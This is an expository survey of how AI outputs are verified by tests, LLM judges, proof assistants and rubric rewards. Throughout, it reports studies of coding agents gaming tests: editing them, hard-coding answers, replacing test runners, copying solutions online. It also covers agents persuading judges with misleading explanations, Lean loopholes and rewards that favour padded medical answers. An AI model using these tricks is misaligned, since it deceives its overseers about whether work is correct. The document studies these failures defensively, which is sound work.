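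Large test suites are less useful than the earlier calculation implied, because tests can be flaky. If each of 50 tests independently fails a correct program 1% of the time, that program passes all of them only about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). Adding tests catches more wrong programs but also rejects more correct ones, unless each test is very reliable.

### When the solver can reach the tests

The calculation also assumed that the solver doesn't know the test inputs. If it does, its program can pass the tests by returning stored answers, even if it is wrong on every other input. Coding agents (models that can open files and run commands) often work in the same folder as the tests so they can check their progress.

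In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often agents misuse this access when they cannot pass the tests honestly. They altered the tests for 349 SWE-bench tasks and 103 programming-contest problems to contradict the written task. In one version of each task, they changed a single expected value, and in another they added tests that contradicted existing ones. They told agents to follow the written task, leave the tests alone, and stop if a test was wrong, so an agent could pass only by violating these instructions.

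On the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5 passed 54% of the time, Claude Opus 4.1 50% and o3 49%. When the tests instead had one changed value, GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9% of the contest problems. Some agents edited the tests, while others wrote code that recognised a test and treated it specially, gave different answers to the same question, or changed what counted as equal.

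Some of these passes may not have been deliberate cheating, because an agent can reasonably think that a test shows what the developer wants better than a vague issue does. Replacing loose instructions with the strictest ones lowered GPT-5's pass rate from 92% to 1% on contest problems with contradictory tests, but only from 66% to 54% on SWE-bench. Giving GPT-5 a way to report the problem and end the task lowered its SWE-bench rate to 9%, but this option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

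Zhong and colleagues also tried restricting access to the tests. Making the tests read-only stopped agents from editing them but not from cheating in other ways. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost nothing, but agents also solved fewer of the original, fair tasks.

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave three commercial agents 154 hard contest problems that they could mostly solve honestly. Most of the tests were in a file the agents could read, and the rest were held out. Nine problems were ambiguous, meaning that the tests accepted only one of several valid answers or broke the problem's own rules. The table shows how often each agent wrote answers to particular tests into its code or had the code read them from the file, and how often it used a heuristic, a shortcut that works on many inputs but doesn't solve the problem.

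| Agent | Stored answers, clear problems | Stored answers, ambiguous problems | Heuristics, clear problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5 | 0.7% | 44.4% | 0.7% |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.1% | 33.3% | 20.7% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 22.2% | 0% |

The rates for ambiguous problems come from only nine problems, so 44.4% is four cases. But all three agents stored answers far more often when the tests were unfair. An honest solution to such a problem may have almost no chance of passing, leaving the agent to choose between failing and gaming the test. Repairing faulty tests may therefore reduce gaming as well as false rejections.

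Newer agents still exploit weak checks. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), seven frontier agents worked on machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts, and 57.1% of their runs counted as reward hacking. Prompts that stressed valid results lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points. The tasks were artificial and designed to offer shortcuts, so the rate is a poor estimate of how often agents cheat in ordinary work. The results do show that many agents will take an available shortcut. The agents often recognised that their submissions were invalid.

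Agents can also tamper with the environment around the tests. The original SWE-Bench Pro harness graded each patch in the container where the agent had been working. Dan and colleagues showed that a scripted agent could get full marks there by replacing the program that ran the tests, without changing any of the project's code. Real agents (Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5 and another model) sometimes changed the environment less directly, by making a fake component outside the patch when they couldn't download the real one. Their code passed in their own container but failed when the researchers tested the patch in a fresh copy.

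Network access was a more common problem. Before the researchers cut it off, one frontier model copied the developers' solutions from the internet on 351 tasks that it appeared to have solved. It solved only 237 of those with the source blocked.

Good defences can stop many of these tricks from earning a reward. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) audited 1,300 attempts at very long software tasks and found that agents had submitted 132 attempted bypasses of the checks, none of which earned a reward. In one case, an agent did a lot of honest work on an interpreter, but then had its code look up which programs the test suite listed as invalid instead of working this out itself. The audit could have missed subtler bypasses.

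### Passing each part but not the whole

Hidden tests can also reveal code that works only in the situations the visible tests cover. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks, from a small data parser to an operating system. The visible tests checked one feature at a time, while the hidden tests combined features. For a database, visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, and a hidden test would do both in one query.

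Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. With Claude Code, the gap between visible and hidden scores was 43 to 48 percentage points. The gap also grew with task size. On tasks whose reference solution had fewer than 10,000 lines, the largest gap was 21 points, but on some tasks with more than 25,000 lines it reached 100, meaning that the program passed every visible test and no hidden ones.

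Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues treat the whole gap as reward hacking. That description fits one agent, which wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs. It fits less well when an agent honestly builds each feature but fails to make the features work together. Weaker models had larger gaps, which lack of skill could explain as easily as willingness to cheat. Either way, a program can score nearly perfectly on the visible tests and still not work.

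Searching longer for a better program didn't reliably close the gap, and sometimes widened it. An agent that keeps revising its code can pass more visible tests by adding narrow fixes, without improving how the parts work together.

### Reading code that has passed

Anyone who reads the code can easily spot a list of memorised answers, even when the program passes every test. Gabor and colleagues used this to compare held-out tests with LLM judges. They held out up to ten tests per problem and separately had judges classify each program as honest, heuristic or reward hacking. People then reviewed the programs that either method flagged.

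Held-out tests missed three heuristics from Claude Code because they happened to work on the hidden inputs as well as the visible ones. GPT-5 identified them as heuristics by reading the code. On the clear problems, GPT-5 wrongly flagged one honest program and missed no known case of gaming. The held-out tests wrongly flagged several honest programs that mishandled an unusual case or ran too slowly.

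The judges did worse when they needed to know what the tests contained. Gabor and colleagues didn't show them the tests, and several judges missed programs written to reproduce an error in one of the tests. Without the test, such a program looks like an honest mistake. The comparison also rests on just 12 confirmed cases across Codex and Claude Code, all in short contest programs.

Larger software is harder to read. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong and colleagues selected only agents that had passed the tests on impossible tasks, so the tests had caught none of them. They then had Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 look for cheating in the agents' records. The judges caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on contest problems. On SWE-bench tasks, which involve larger software, Sonnet 4 caught only 42% to 50% and Opus 4 caught 57% to 65%.

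Persuasion was part of the reason. In one task, the agent was supposed to stop a database tool from using outdated setting names, but an altered test required the tool to prefer an outdated name. The agent made the test pass and said it was maintaining backward compatibility, meaning support for older software. Opus 4 accepted this explanation, although the change contradicted the task. It isn't clear whether the agent was misleading the judge or had misunderstood the task. A judge that reads the agent's account of its work can catch gaming that tests miss, but it can also be persuaded by that account, which has no effect on a test run.

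Reading the code can also catch tampering that one of SWE-Bench Pro V2's safeguards misses. Testing a patch in a fresh container keeps out any tampering done outside the patch, but a fake component inside the patch goes into the new container with it, so Dan and colleagues also inspect the patches for signs of fake components.

### Tests and judges on ordinary code

When nobody is gaming the tests, running code is usually better evidence of correctness than reading it. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) compared judges' verdicts with test results and analysed cases where a judge rejected code that passed. In 19% of these, the judge had misread what the code did. In a few of the analysed cases, however, the code was wrong and the tests had missed the error. The judges also systematically underrated code written by people compared with code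 written by language models. Who wrote the code doesn't affect test results in this way, unless the author also influenced the tests.

Human verdicts on patches, like those on research proposals, are an uncertain standard for an LLM judge. *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation Using an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) had human raters assess 115 patches, and they agreed unanimously on only 81 before discussion. An LLM judge disagreed with the final human verdict on 25 patches. It accepted 22 of these that the humans had rejected, most often because it overlooked a requirement or took a different view of unnecessary changes. The human raters had also initially disagreed with each other on 14 of those 22.

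Developers have nevertheless trained models to grade patches without running them, partly because setting up a working container for every task is expensive. *R2E-Gym* (2025) describes one such grader. It reads the full record of an agent's work and predicts whether the patch is correct by answering yes or no. The score comes from the probabilities it gives to the two answers:

score = P(yes) ÷ (P(yes) + P(no))

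If the grading model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" a probability of 0.2, the score is 0.75. A test run would give only a pass or a fail. If all of a model's attempts at a task fail, the test results don't show which came closest, but graded scores can rank them. *SWE-RM* (2025) uses scores from an execution-free grader in reinforcement learning for this reason, and because test suites are often noisy. It also notes that such a grader needs to be well calibrated, meaning that about 75% of the patches it scores at 0.75 should be correct.

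These graders bring back the problems of judging by reading. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) warns that execution-free methods can be less reliable and sometimes respond to style rather than function. The grader in *R2E-Gym* also reads whatever the agent wrote while working, so confident claims about the patch could influence its score. Weighting such a score against test results raises further problems, covered in a later section.

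### What tests leave out

A test can check only what someone thought to specify. If a customer expects a program to back up a file before deleting it, but neither the instructions nor the tests mention this, a program without backups passes. Adding a hidden test for the backup creates the fault OpenAI found in SWE-bench, because the program fails for breaking a rule nobody stated. A reader may guess the requirement from the rest of the project, but the guess can be wrong.

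Security is difficult to test for a related reason. A log-in function can accept every correct password in the tests, reject every wrong one, and still let in someone who enters a specially constructed user name. A programmer can write a test for an attack they know about, but passing it doesn't show that the function resists other attacks. Reading the code can help, as it did in Thornton's experiment with short programs. Formal proofs, which the next section covers, can rule out some kinds of flaw for every input.

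Tests of behaviour also reveal little about how easy the code is to maintain. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation group METR had four maintainers of open-source projects review 296 patches from AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025 and decide whether they would accept each one. The maintainers didn't know who had written the patches. They also reviewed patches by human developers that the projects had already accepted, and accepted only 68% of them.

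METR used that 68% to adjust for how strict and inconsistent the reviewers were, so a model whose patches passed review 34% of the time would get an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. They rejected some for poor style or failing to follow the project's standards, and others because the patch broke other code or didn't fix the issue. Better tests might have caught the last two problems, but the tests never measured style.

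One disadvantage for the models in this comparison is that they could not revise their patches after feedback, as a human developer normally would. METR also studied only three projects, and newer models may write better code. Even so, a developer who wants patches that people will accept needs some judgement of quality after the tests, and an LLM judge can provide part of it. *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (2025) describes a company that uses an LLM judge to decide which automatically written patches its engineers see. On a benchmark of human verdicts, the judge filtered out 72 unacceptable patches and 11 acceptable ones.

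## What formal and symbolic checks add

Tests show only that a program works on the inputs someone tried. A formal proof can cover every input, and a computer can check it by fixed rules, regardless of what the writer says about it. But a person or a language model still has to write the statement to be proved, and the proof doesn't show that it matches what they meant.

### How a proof assistant grades

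A proof assistant, such as Lean, is a program that checks proofs in a formal language. OpenAI used Lean for several of its mathematical results in 2026. Suppose a model has to prove that the whole numbers from 1 to n add up to n(n + 1)/2. A symbolic answer checker might try the formula at n = 3 and n = 10, which leaves every other value unchecked.

To use Lean, someone first writes the claim as a formal statement about every natural number n. The model then submits a proof. It might show that the formula holds for n = 0, and that whenever it holds for n it also holds for n + 1, because

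n(n + 1)/2 + (n + 1) = (n + 1)(n + 2)/2

Lean turns this argument into a much longer one made of elementary steps and passes it to the kernel, a small program that applies the rules of the logic. The kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows the rules and the steps together establish the formal statement. The model can use unreliable tools to find the proof, because the kernel checks whatever they produce. Comments never reach the kernel, so any praise or expert endorsements in them have no effect.

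A program that grades Lean proofs has to close two loopholes. Lean lets people write "sorry" in place of a missing proof while they work on the rest of a file, and the file still compiles with a warning. A writer can also add an axiom, an assumption that the kernel accepts without proof, and the axiom could be the claim to be proved. *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4*, a public collection of formal statements of famous problems, therefore counts a proof as a solution only if it contains no "sorry" and uses only Lean's three standard axioms. Lean can list the axioms behind any proof, so this is easy to check.

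*Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a guide to using language models in economic theory, recommends verification from a source that "the prover cannot satisfy by agreement", such as a proof assistant's kernel. LLM judges of prose proofs often don't meet this standard.

### Grading proofs in prose

Mathematicians mostly write proofs in prose, which an LLM judge can read without translation. These proofs are hard to grade because there may be no final answer to match. As *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) points out, all the steps after a false one can be valid in themselves, so the error may not be apparent from a superficial reading.

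*QEDBENCH* (2026), a study of LLM judges on university-level proofs, reports on a problem that asked for a proof of a false statement. Some models "proved" it by inventing facts, including that the polynomials in two variables form a principal ideal domain, although they are a standard textbook counterexample. Nearly every frontier judge gave these proofs 0.9 out of 1.

In another problem, half of the statement was false, and some models correctly gave a counterexample. Judges marked these answers down for not proving what the problem asked. Gemini 3.0 Pro gave one of them 0.9, even though its evaluation described the answer as more insightful than the problem. A correct refutation and an invented proof could therefore earn the same grade. These are individual cases, so they don't show how often judges fail.

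Judges are likely to encounter such proofs. According to *Theorist Toolbox*, the strongest model tested on BrokenMath, a benchmark of theorems altered to be false, still "proved" about 29% of them. A proof assistant would reject all these attempts if the theorems were formalized accurately, because a false statement has no valid proof.

*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) gives a more systematic comparison, with 10 invalid and 11 valid proofs. The baseline LLM graders detected none of the flawed statements in the invalid proofs. They also rejected valid proofs, sometimes for gaps that didn't exist. An agent that checked one step at a time found the flaw in all 10 invalid proofs and accepted 8 of the 11 valid ones. That is a large improvement, but with only 10 invalid proofs, a grader that misses a quarter of all flaws would still catch every one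 about 6% of the time.

The three valid proofs that the agent didn't accept relied on unstated conventions. One inverted the entries of a matrix, which is impossible if any diagonal entry is zero. The problem's stated condition allowed zeros on the diagonal, but the human expert had followed the field's usual convention and assumed those entries were positive. The agent was right about the condition as written, although the expert had correctly understood what was intended. Anyone formalizing the theorem in Lean would have had to choose whether to allow zeros on the diagonal or require positive entries.

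LLM judges and people also disagree about what is wrong with a proof. In *GTBench* (2026), which covers graph theory, three experts and an LLM judge assessed answers from five models. The judge's agreement with each expert ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, mostly within what the study calls moderate. On one topic, the experts and the judge found failures in all five models, but the experts attributed them to invented facts and the judge to the wrong method. Yet the judge and the experts gave GPT-5 almost the same accuracy on graduate-level questions (82% and 81%), so a judge can get a model's average about right and still misidentify its errors.

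These graders mostly faced mistakes that models made while trying to solve the problem. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) built a system called TROJAN that uses rounds of self-criticism to produce deceptive proofs in large numbers. A grader that catches ordinary mistakes may do worse on proofs like these, and a prover could also learn to write them during training.

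### A valid proof of the wrong statement

The kernel settles whether a proof establishes the formal statement. It can't settle whether the formal statement says what someone meant. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. A faithful version would be:

Every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes.

A small slip gives a different statement:

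For every even n > 2, there are numbers p and q such that if p and q are both prime, then p + q = n.

The second version has a one-line proof, which sets both p and q to 4 for every n. Since 4 isn't prime, the "if" part is false, and in logic an "if … then" statement with a false "if" part counts as true. The kernel would correctly accept this proof, but a grader that then reported a proof of Goldbach's conjecture would be wrong.

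People make such mistakes in serious work. A review of *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4* in September 2026 found several, and the collection now documents them:

| Problem | Fault in the formal statement | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Hodge conjecture | The geometric objects it describes could have no complex points, so no such objects existed | The statement was true because it applied to nothing |
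| P versus NP | Every decision problem counted as belonging to NP | P ≠ NP became provable without addressing the real question |
| Yang–Mills existence | Nothing tied the theory to the Yang–Mills equations or to relativity | A two-dimensional toy model would satisfy it |

The Hodge statement's second fault was that it left an important map undefined. Once someone repaired the first fault, setting that map to zero would have made the statement false. So the kernel could at some point have accepted a proof or a refutation that had no bearing on the real conjecture.

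The collection now includes tests of its own statements. Some confirm that a definition has the properties it should have, and others show that a rejected version was too easy to prove. Anyone who changes a statement should add a test showing that the new one isn't trivially provable or refutable. Like software tests, these can miss faults nobody thought to look for.

Mistranslation can also be a form of reward hacking. If a model writes both the statement and the proof, and is rewarded whenever the kernel accepts the proof, it will earn more reward by writing statements that are easy to prove. The developer can prevent this by setting the formal statement beforehand and checking that the submission hasn't changed it or the definitions it uses, much as a harness keeps a coding agent away from the tests.

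### Translating the argument as well

A Lean proof shows that a theorem is true if its final statement faithfully expresses the theorem. Using Lean to grade a prose proof also requires each Lean step to match a step in the prose.

In September 2026 OpenAI released a paper and Lean code that solve the Navier–Stokes problem by proving that solutions of the equations for fluid flow can blow up in finite time. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) found that the Lean code often places stronger conditions on the derivatives of functions than the corresponding results in the paper do, for example in an estimate in Lemma 8.6. If a lemma in Lean assumes more than the lemma in the paper, Lean has checked an easier claim, and the paper's lemma could still be wrong.

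Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, who led the comparison, thinks the Lean code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). OpenAI said its models might have found two different proofs. If so, the theorem is secure, but the Lean code doesn't verify the argument in the paper. The comparison covers one very long proof, so it doesn't measure how often models mistranslate shorter ones.

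Translation can also make sound proofs fail. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses Lean to label the steps of 10,634 prose proofs as right or wrong without human help. A judge disputed only one of the 52 proofs labelled correct in a sample it read. The error labels were much less reliable. A blind audit of 30 steps classed as mathematical errors found that 13 were sound, and most of these had been mislabelled because the Lean version failed for formal reasons.

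At least with this method, a pass is therefore much stronger evidence that a proof is correct than a failure is that it is wrong. The same is true of programs that match final answers.

### What the Yang–Mills committee had to check

Yang–Mills theory is a set of equations that physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. Solving one of the Millennium Prize problems requires proving that the quantum version exists as a well-defined mathematical object and that it has a "mass gap", which rules out massless particles. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI announced a computer-checked proof of existence.

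The blog post *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026) quotes the company's announcement that its models wrote the prose proof by September 9 and finished the Lean version on October 16. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the prose runs to 1,147 pages and the Lean code to about a million lines. Five outside physicists and mathematicians, who formed a committee to assess the work, said they did not claim to fully understand the prose proof. Without Lean's kernel, they would have had to follow all of it before accepting the result.

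Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) mostly checked that the proof's statements meant what they were supposed to mean. In a November 3 statement in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, they said they were checking that the definitions and the problem statement matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and that the Lean version matched the informal account. A week later they said they were satisfied.

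According to their statement of November 25, the formal theorem that OpenAI first offered was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory it constructed was Yang–Mills theory. Douglas, Gross and colleagues therefore wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed. The public collection's Yang–Mills statement had a more severe version of the same fault. The kernel could not detect the fault in either case, because a weak theorem can still have a valid proof.

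They also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work that the construction relies on. Mint traces the techniques to Tadeusz Balaban, who developed them in the 1980s. A proof assistant has no record of who first had an idea, so a grader who cares about originality has to check attribution separately.

Some of the remaining disagreement is about what the prize problem asks for, and it could persist even if both sides agreed about every line of the Lean code. The problem's official description, by Edward Witten and the committee member Arthur Jaffe, excludes "weak existence" unless the proof also establishes further properties. Weak existence means showing that a series of approximations has some limit, which may leave much about that limit unknown. The blog post *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* argues that OpenAI proved only weak existence and so did not solve the existence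 half of the problem. The committee judged that OpenAI had solved it, and Witten told Mint that the proof was a "very important milestone".

Even the choice of definitions can be controversial. Earlier in 2026, Douglas, Hoback and colleagues formalized a much simpler quantum field theory in Lean and proved that it satisfied a particular set of axioms (*Formalization of QFT*). The blog post *Formalization of QFT?* objected that physicists have no accepted definition of a quantum field theory, and that a different established set of axioms would have made most of the work unnecessary. Formal proof makes the reasoning verifiable, but in a field like this the formal statement still partly reflects a scientific judgement on which competent people differ.

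### Deriving a verdict from small facts

Outside mathematics, people rarely state their requirements precisely enough for a proof assistant. Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tried to get around this in *FORMALJUDGE* by having a language model turn a request into precise rules. Their system assesses the record of what an AI agent did.

In one example, a user asks for a trip to Paris for at most $800, with the hotel stay starting on the day they arrive if they fly. The agent books a $450 flight that arrives on March 16 and a $300 hotel stay that starts on March 15. FormalJudge breaks the request into small facts, such as the total cost and the two dates. Ordinary code reads the facts it can from structured data, and a language model determines the rest from the relevant part of the record.

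FormalJudge then writes the rules in Dafny, a programming language with built-in support for proofs, and the logic solver Z3 checks whether the facts satisfy all of them. The $750 cost is within the budget, but the hotel booking starts before the flight arrives, so the verdict is "unsafe".

The example also contains a mistranslation. The user wanted the hotel stay to start on the arrival day, but the formal rule requires only that it not start before then. A stay starting on March 20 would satisfy the rule, so Z3 would accept a trip that left the traveller without a room for four nights.

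Zhou and colleagues compared FormalJudge with a plain LLM judge and with a judge that could write and run checks in Python. Claude 4.5 Opus was the underlying model each time. The table gives accuracy averaged over records from seven agent models:

| Benchmark | Plain judge | Judge with Python checks | FormalJudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench (avoiding harmful actions) | 59.9% | 66.4% | 76.2% |
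| VitaBench (following a user's requirements) | 66.2% | 69.8% | 74.8% |
| Deceivers (detecting made-up results) | 65.4% | 74.7% | 93.7% |

FormalJudge had the highest accuracy for every agent on every benchmark. It outperformed the plain judge by an average of 17.7 percentage points in the published results, though the paper's summary gives 16.6. Python checks improved on the plain judge by 6.5 points.

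Zhou and colleagues attribute FormalJudge's advantage over Python to formal proof. They argue that a Python script checks particular cases and may contain bugs, while Z3 proves that the logic is sound for all possible inputs. This explanation is doubtful because each verdict concerns one record with fixed facts, and Python can determine that 750 is less than 800 as reliably as Z3 can. Z3 also can't detect that a rule about hotel dates is too loose.

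The advantage may come mainly from the small questions. On Deceivers, just giving the plain judge a well-organised version of the record raised its accuracy to 73.9%, almost as high as with Python. Researchers could test this by giving the Python judge the same facts and rules as FormalJudge and comparing their verdicts.

The accuracy figures also depend on other LLM judges. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus each assessed every record three times, and Zhou and colleagues treated the majority verdict as the correct answer. If an agent's misleading account persuaded this panel, FormalJudge would lose accuracy by rejecting it. Claude 4.5 Opus cast a third of the panel's votes, yet as the plain judge it agreed with the panel only 64% of the time. This surprisingly low figure may mean that the panel had better instructions or saw more of each record.

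### Whether FormalJudge is immune to persuasion

Zhou and colleagues write that FormalJudge is immune to persuasive manipulation because the verifier uses only facts from the agent's actions and their results, and ignores the agent's explanations. This is true of Z3, which never receives the agent's prose, but not necessarily of the language model that extracts the facts. That model reads part of the record, and if it wrongly answers "yes", Z3 treats the answer as certain.

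The results suggest that FormalJudge is harder to mislead than a plain judge. Zhou and colleagues sorted the records into four levels, from those in which the agent left out a problem to those in which it invented files and long false explanations. FormalJudge's detection rate stayed fairly stable across the levels, while the rates of some plain judges based on small open models fell below 25%. In a separate test with deceptive and honest records, LLM judges were right 78% to 85% of the time on agents with 7 billion parameters but only 62% to 71% on agents with 72 billion. FormalJudge's accuracy stayed between 91% and 96%, even when a 7B model extracted the facts. A small model may be able to answer a narrow question about a record even if it would be misled when judging the whole record.

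But these experiments sorted existing records by the kind of deception they contained. They didn't test agents that knew how FormalJudge worked and tried to mislead its fact extractor, which is the test needed to show immunity.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why such an agent might succeed. Suppose a verdict depends on ten facts, and the model gets each one right 98% of the time, independently. It gets all ten right 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰), so it wrongly rejects 18% of good records. An agent that broke one rule passes only if the model gets that one fact wrong and the other nine right, which happens less than 2% of the time. But the agent only has to persuade the model that one particular thing happened, not that its work is good overall. If a persuasive message raises the error rate on that fact to 30%, the agent passes 25% of the time.

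Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the remaining errors come mainly from the language model, which sometimes breaks a request down badly or extracts the wrong facts. They also warn that someone could design an agent to satisfy the formal rules while pursuing a hidden aim. Such an agent can use the rules as precise guidance. When Claude 4.5 Opus revised its work using FormalJudge's rules and the violations FormalJudge had found, its safety score rose from 70.7% to 99.8% in three rounds. That is useful if the rules capture what the user wants, but an agent could also learn from the same feedback that a late hotel booking passes.

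A direct test of immunity would keep an agent's actions fixed, rewrite its messages in many styles, and count how many extracted facts change. Facts that ordinary code reads from a booking system, such as a price, shouldn't change. The most vulnerable facts would be those that require interpretation, such as whether the agent gave the user a clear warning.

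## Combining a judge with a checker in one score

Most real tasks mix criteria that can be checked with criteria that require judgment. Suppose an editor wants a summary of a news article that is at most 100 words long, agrees with the article, includes the main points and reads well. A program can check the length, and comparing the summary with the article can settle most questions of accuracy, but competent editors may disagree about which points matter most and how well the summary reads. If a developer asks a judge for one score covering all four criteria, elegant sentences can make up for an invented fact.

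### Dividing a summary into parts

The developer can instead grade each requirement by the firmest method available:

| Requirement | How to grade it | What a model still decides |
|---|---|---|
| At most 100 words | A program counts the words | Nothing |
| Agrees with the article | Split the summary into single claims and compare each with the article | What the claims are, and whether the article supports them |
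| Includes the main points | List the points beforehand and look for each one | Whether the summary makes each point |
| Reads well | An LLM judge scores fluency | Everything |

Persuasive text can affect every row except the word count, at least to some degree. Suppose the summary says that the mayor resigned on Tuesday because of an audit. A model has to split this into a resignation, a date and a cause, then decide whether the article supports each one. It might overlook the cause, or accept it because the article mentions an audit somewhere.

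Narrow questions probably make manipulation harder, as they seemed to in FormalJudge. The developer can also limit the input to each step. The model that checks a claim needs only that claim and the article, so a boast elsewhere in the summary doesn't reach it unless the splitting step passes the boast on as a claim.

### Weighted sums and gates

The developer then needs a rule for combining the scores, and the rule determines how much a manipulated part is worth. Take code graded by tests and by a judge of style, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4:

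score = 0.6 × share of tests passed + 0.4 × judge's score

One program is correct but plainly written. Another fails one test in five, but the judge gives it full marks because of its comments. The last column shows a different rule, a gate, which gives zero to any program that fails a test.

| Program | Tests | Judge | Weighted sum | With a gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, plain style | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
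| Wrong, inflated judge score | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.88 | 0 |

The wrong program wins under the weighted sum. If the judge had given it 0.5 as well, it would have scored 0.68 and lost. With these weights, raising the judge's score from 0 to 1 adds 0.4, which makes up for failing two thirds of the tests.

Giving the judge a smaller weight reduces this gain, but the weight has to be very small to protect correctness completely. With five tests, correct code is certain to score higher than code that fails one of them only if the judge's weight is below 1/6. With 50 tests, the weight has to be below 1/51, or about 2%, so style has little effect on the score.

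A gate avoids this trade-off because the judge's score can count heavily among programs that pass the tests and not at all among those that fail. Manipulating the judge can still change which of two correct programs scores higher, and the gate doesn't protect against code that passes by gaming the tests.

The gate also discards partial credit. A program that fails one test in five scores the same as an empty file. This is a problem in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from differences between its attempts at the same task. If the model writes a fully correct program 5% of the time, then in 66% of batches of eight attempts, all eight will score zero and the model will learn nothing from them.

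Test errors also lower a gated score more than a weighted sum. If one of the five tests wrongly rejects the correct program, the weighted sum drops from 0.80 to 0.68, but the gated score drops to zero. With the 50 slightly flaky tests from the earlier calculation, a correct program's weighted sum drops by 0.006 on average, but its gated score drops to zero 39% of the time.

A compromise is to keep the credit for tests and withhold only the judge's part until every test passes. The wrong program then gets 0.48, and a correct one always gets at least 0.60. An inflated style score adds nothing to a failing program's total, but the model can still learn from passing four tests instead of three. A faulty test would lower the correct program's score from 0.80 to 0.48, so this rule still magnifies test errors, though less than the full gate.

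### Rubrics as rewards

Many tasks have no tests to use as a gate. A rubric can serve a similar purpose, but a model still has to apply it. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or scientific question, guided by a reference answer. The model labelled each criterion as essential (weight 1.0), important (0.7), optional (0.3) or a pitfall to avoid (0.9). They then trained a 7B model, using as the reward either the weighted share of criteria met or a single score from 1 to 10 that the judge gave after reading the whole rubric.

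The single score worked best overall. Compared with a judge that scored from 1 to 10 without a rubric, it improved results by up to 31% on HealthBench (medical conversations with criteria written by physicians) and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond (multiple-choice science questions). A fixed list of general criteria, such as conciseness, did worse than criteria written for each question.

The larger gain is less certain because GPT-4o-mini both provided the rewards in training and graded the HealthBench answers, and Mahmoud and colleagues found it easy to exploit. The multiple-choice result is better evidence of real improvement, since a persuasive explanation can't change which option is correct.

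### Higher scores and worse answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a 2026 study of medical advice, tested what happens when a model learns to collect points. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) used two measures. Coverage was the score on HealthBench's detailed criteria for each question, the kind of criteria that training rewarded. Appropriateness was the score on separate criteria, written by physicians and kept out of training, about whether the answer made the right decision for the user. A language model applied both sets of criteria. The table gives results for a 4B model, out of 100:

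| Reward in training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum of single criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, with half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in groups that must hold together | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups with conditions for failure | 35.0 | 36.8 |

With the weighted sum, coverage rose but appropriateness fell by more than half. When a user wrote only that their baby had a fever, the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. One criterion was that the model should not bury the advice to see a doctor in a long answer.

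The incentive was already visible before training, when the researchers edited the untrained model's answers and recorded how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the weighted sum by 7.3 points. Deleting the key advice, the most important sentence, lowered it by only 0.9 points, while a paraphrase alone changed it by about 1 point. When the reward required all the criteria in a group to be met together, naming an item no longer raised it.

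The same study attributes the fall in appropriateness to the weighted sum, while Mahmoud and colleagues attribute it to rubrics that leave out important faults. The table supports both explanations. Changing only how the criteria were combined recovered about a third of the loss, so the sum explains part of it. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the rest to the groups, whose scores are still added together. But putting all the criteria into one group, which leaves nothing to add, gave an appropriateness score of 36.9, no better than using several groups. Missing criteria may therefore explain much of the remaining loss. In the experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, the share of criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% among those asking for content, but fell from 51.6% to 49.6% among those about avoiding errors or unwanted content.

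These results also suggest that a developer can get most of the benefit by scoring related criteria together, without a strict gate that requires every one to be met. Partial credit within each group produced an appropriateness score of 36.3, about the same as all-or-nothing credit. When all the criteria were in one group, every answer received the same reward in about two thirds of the batches, which is the problem described above for code.

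Training on the weighted sum lowered appropriateness in medicine, science and dialogue, but unexpectedly raised it by 16 points in writing, the most subjective of the four tasks. The researchers could not explain the difference, but extra material may do less harm in a story than in an urgent medical answer.

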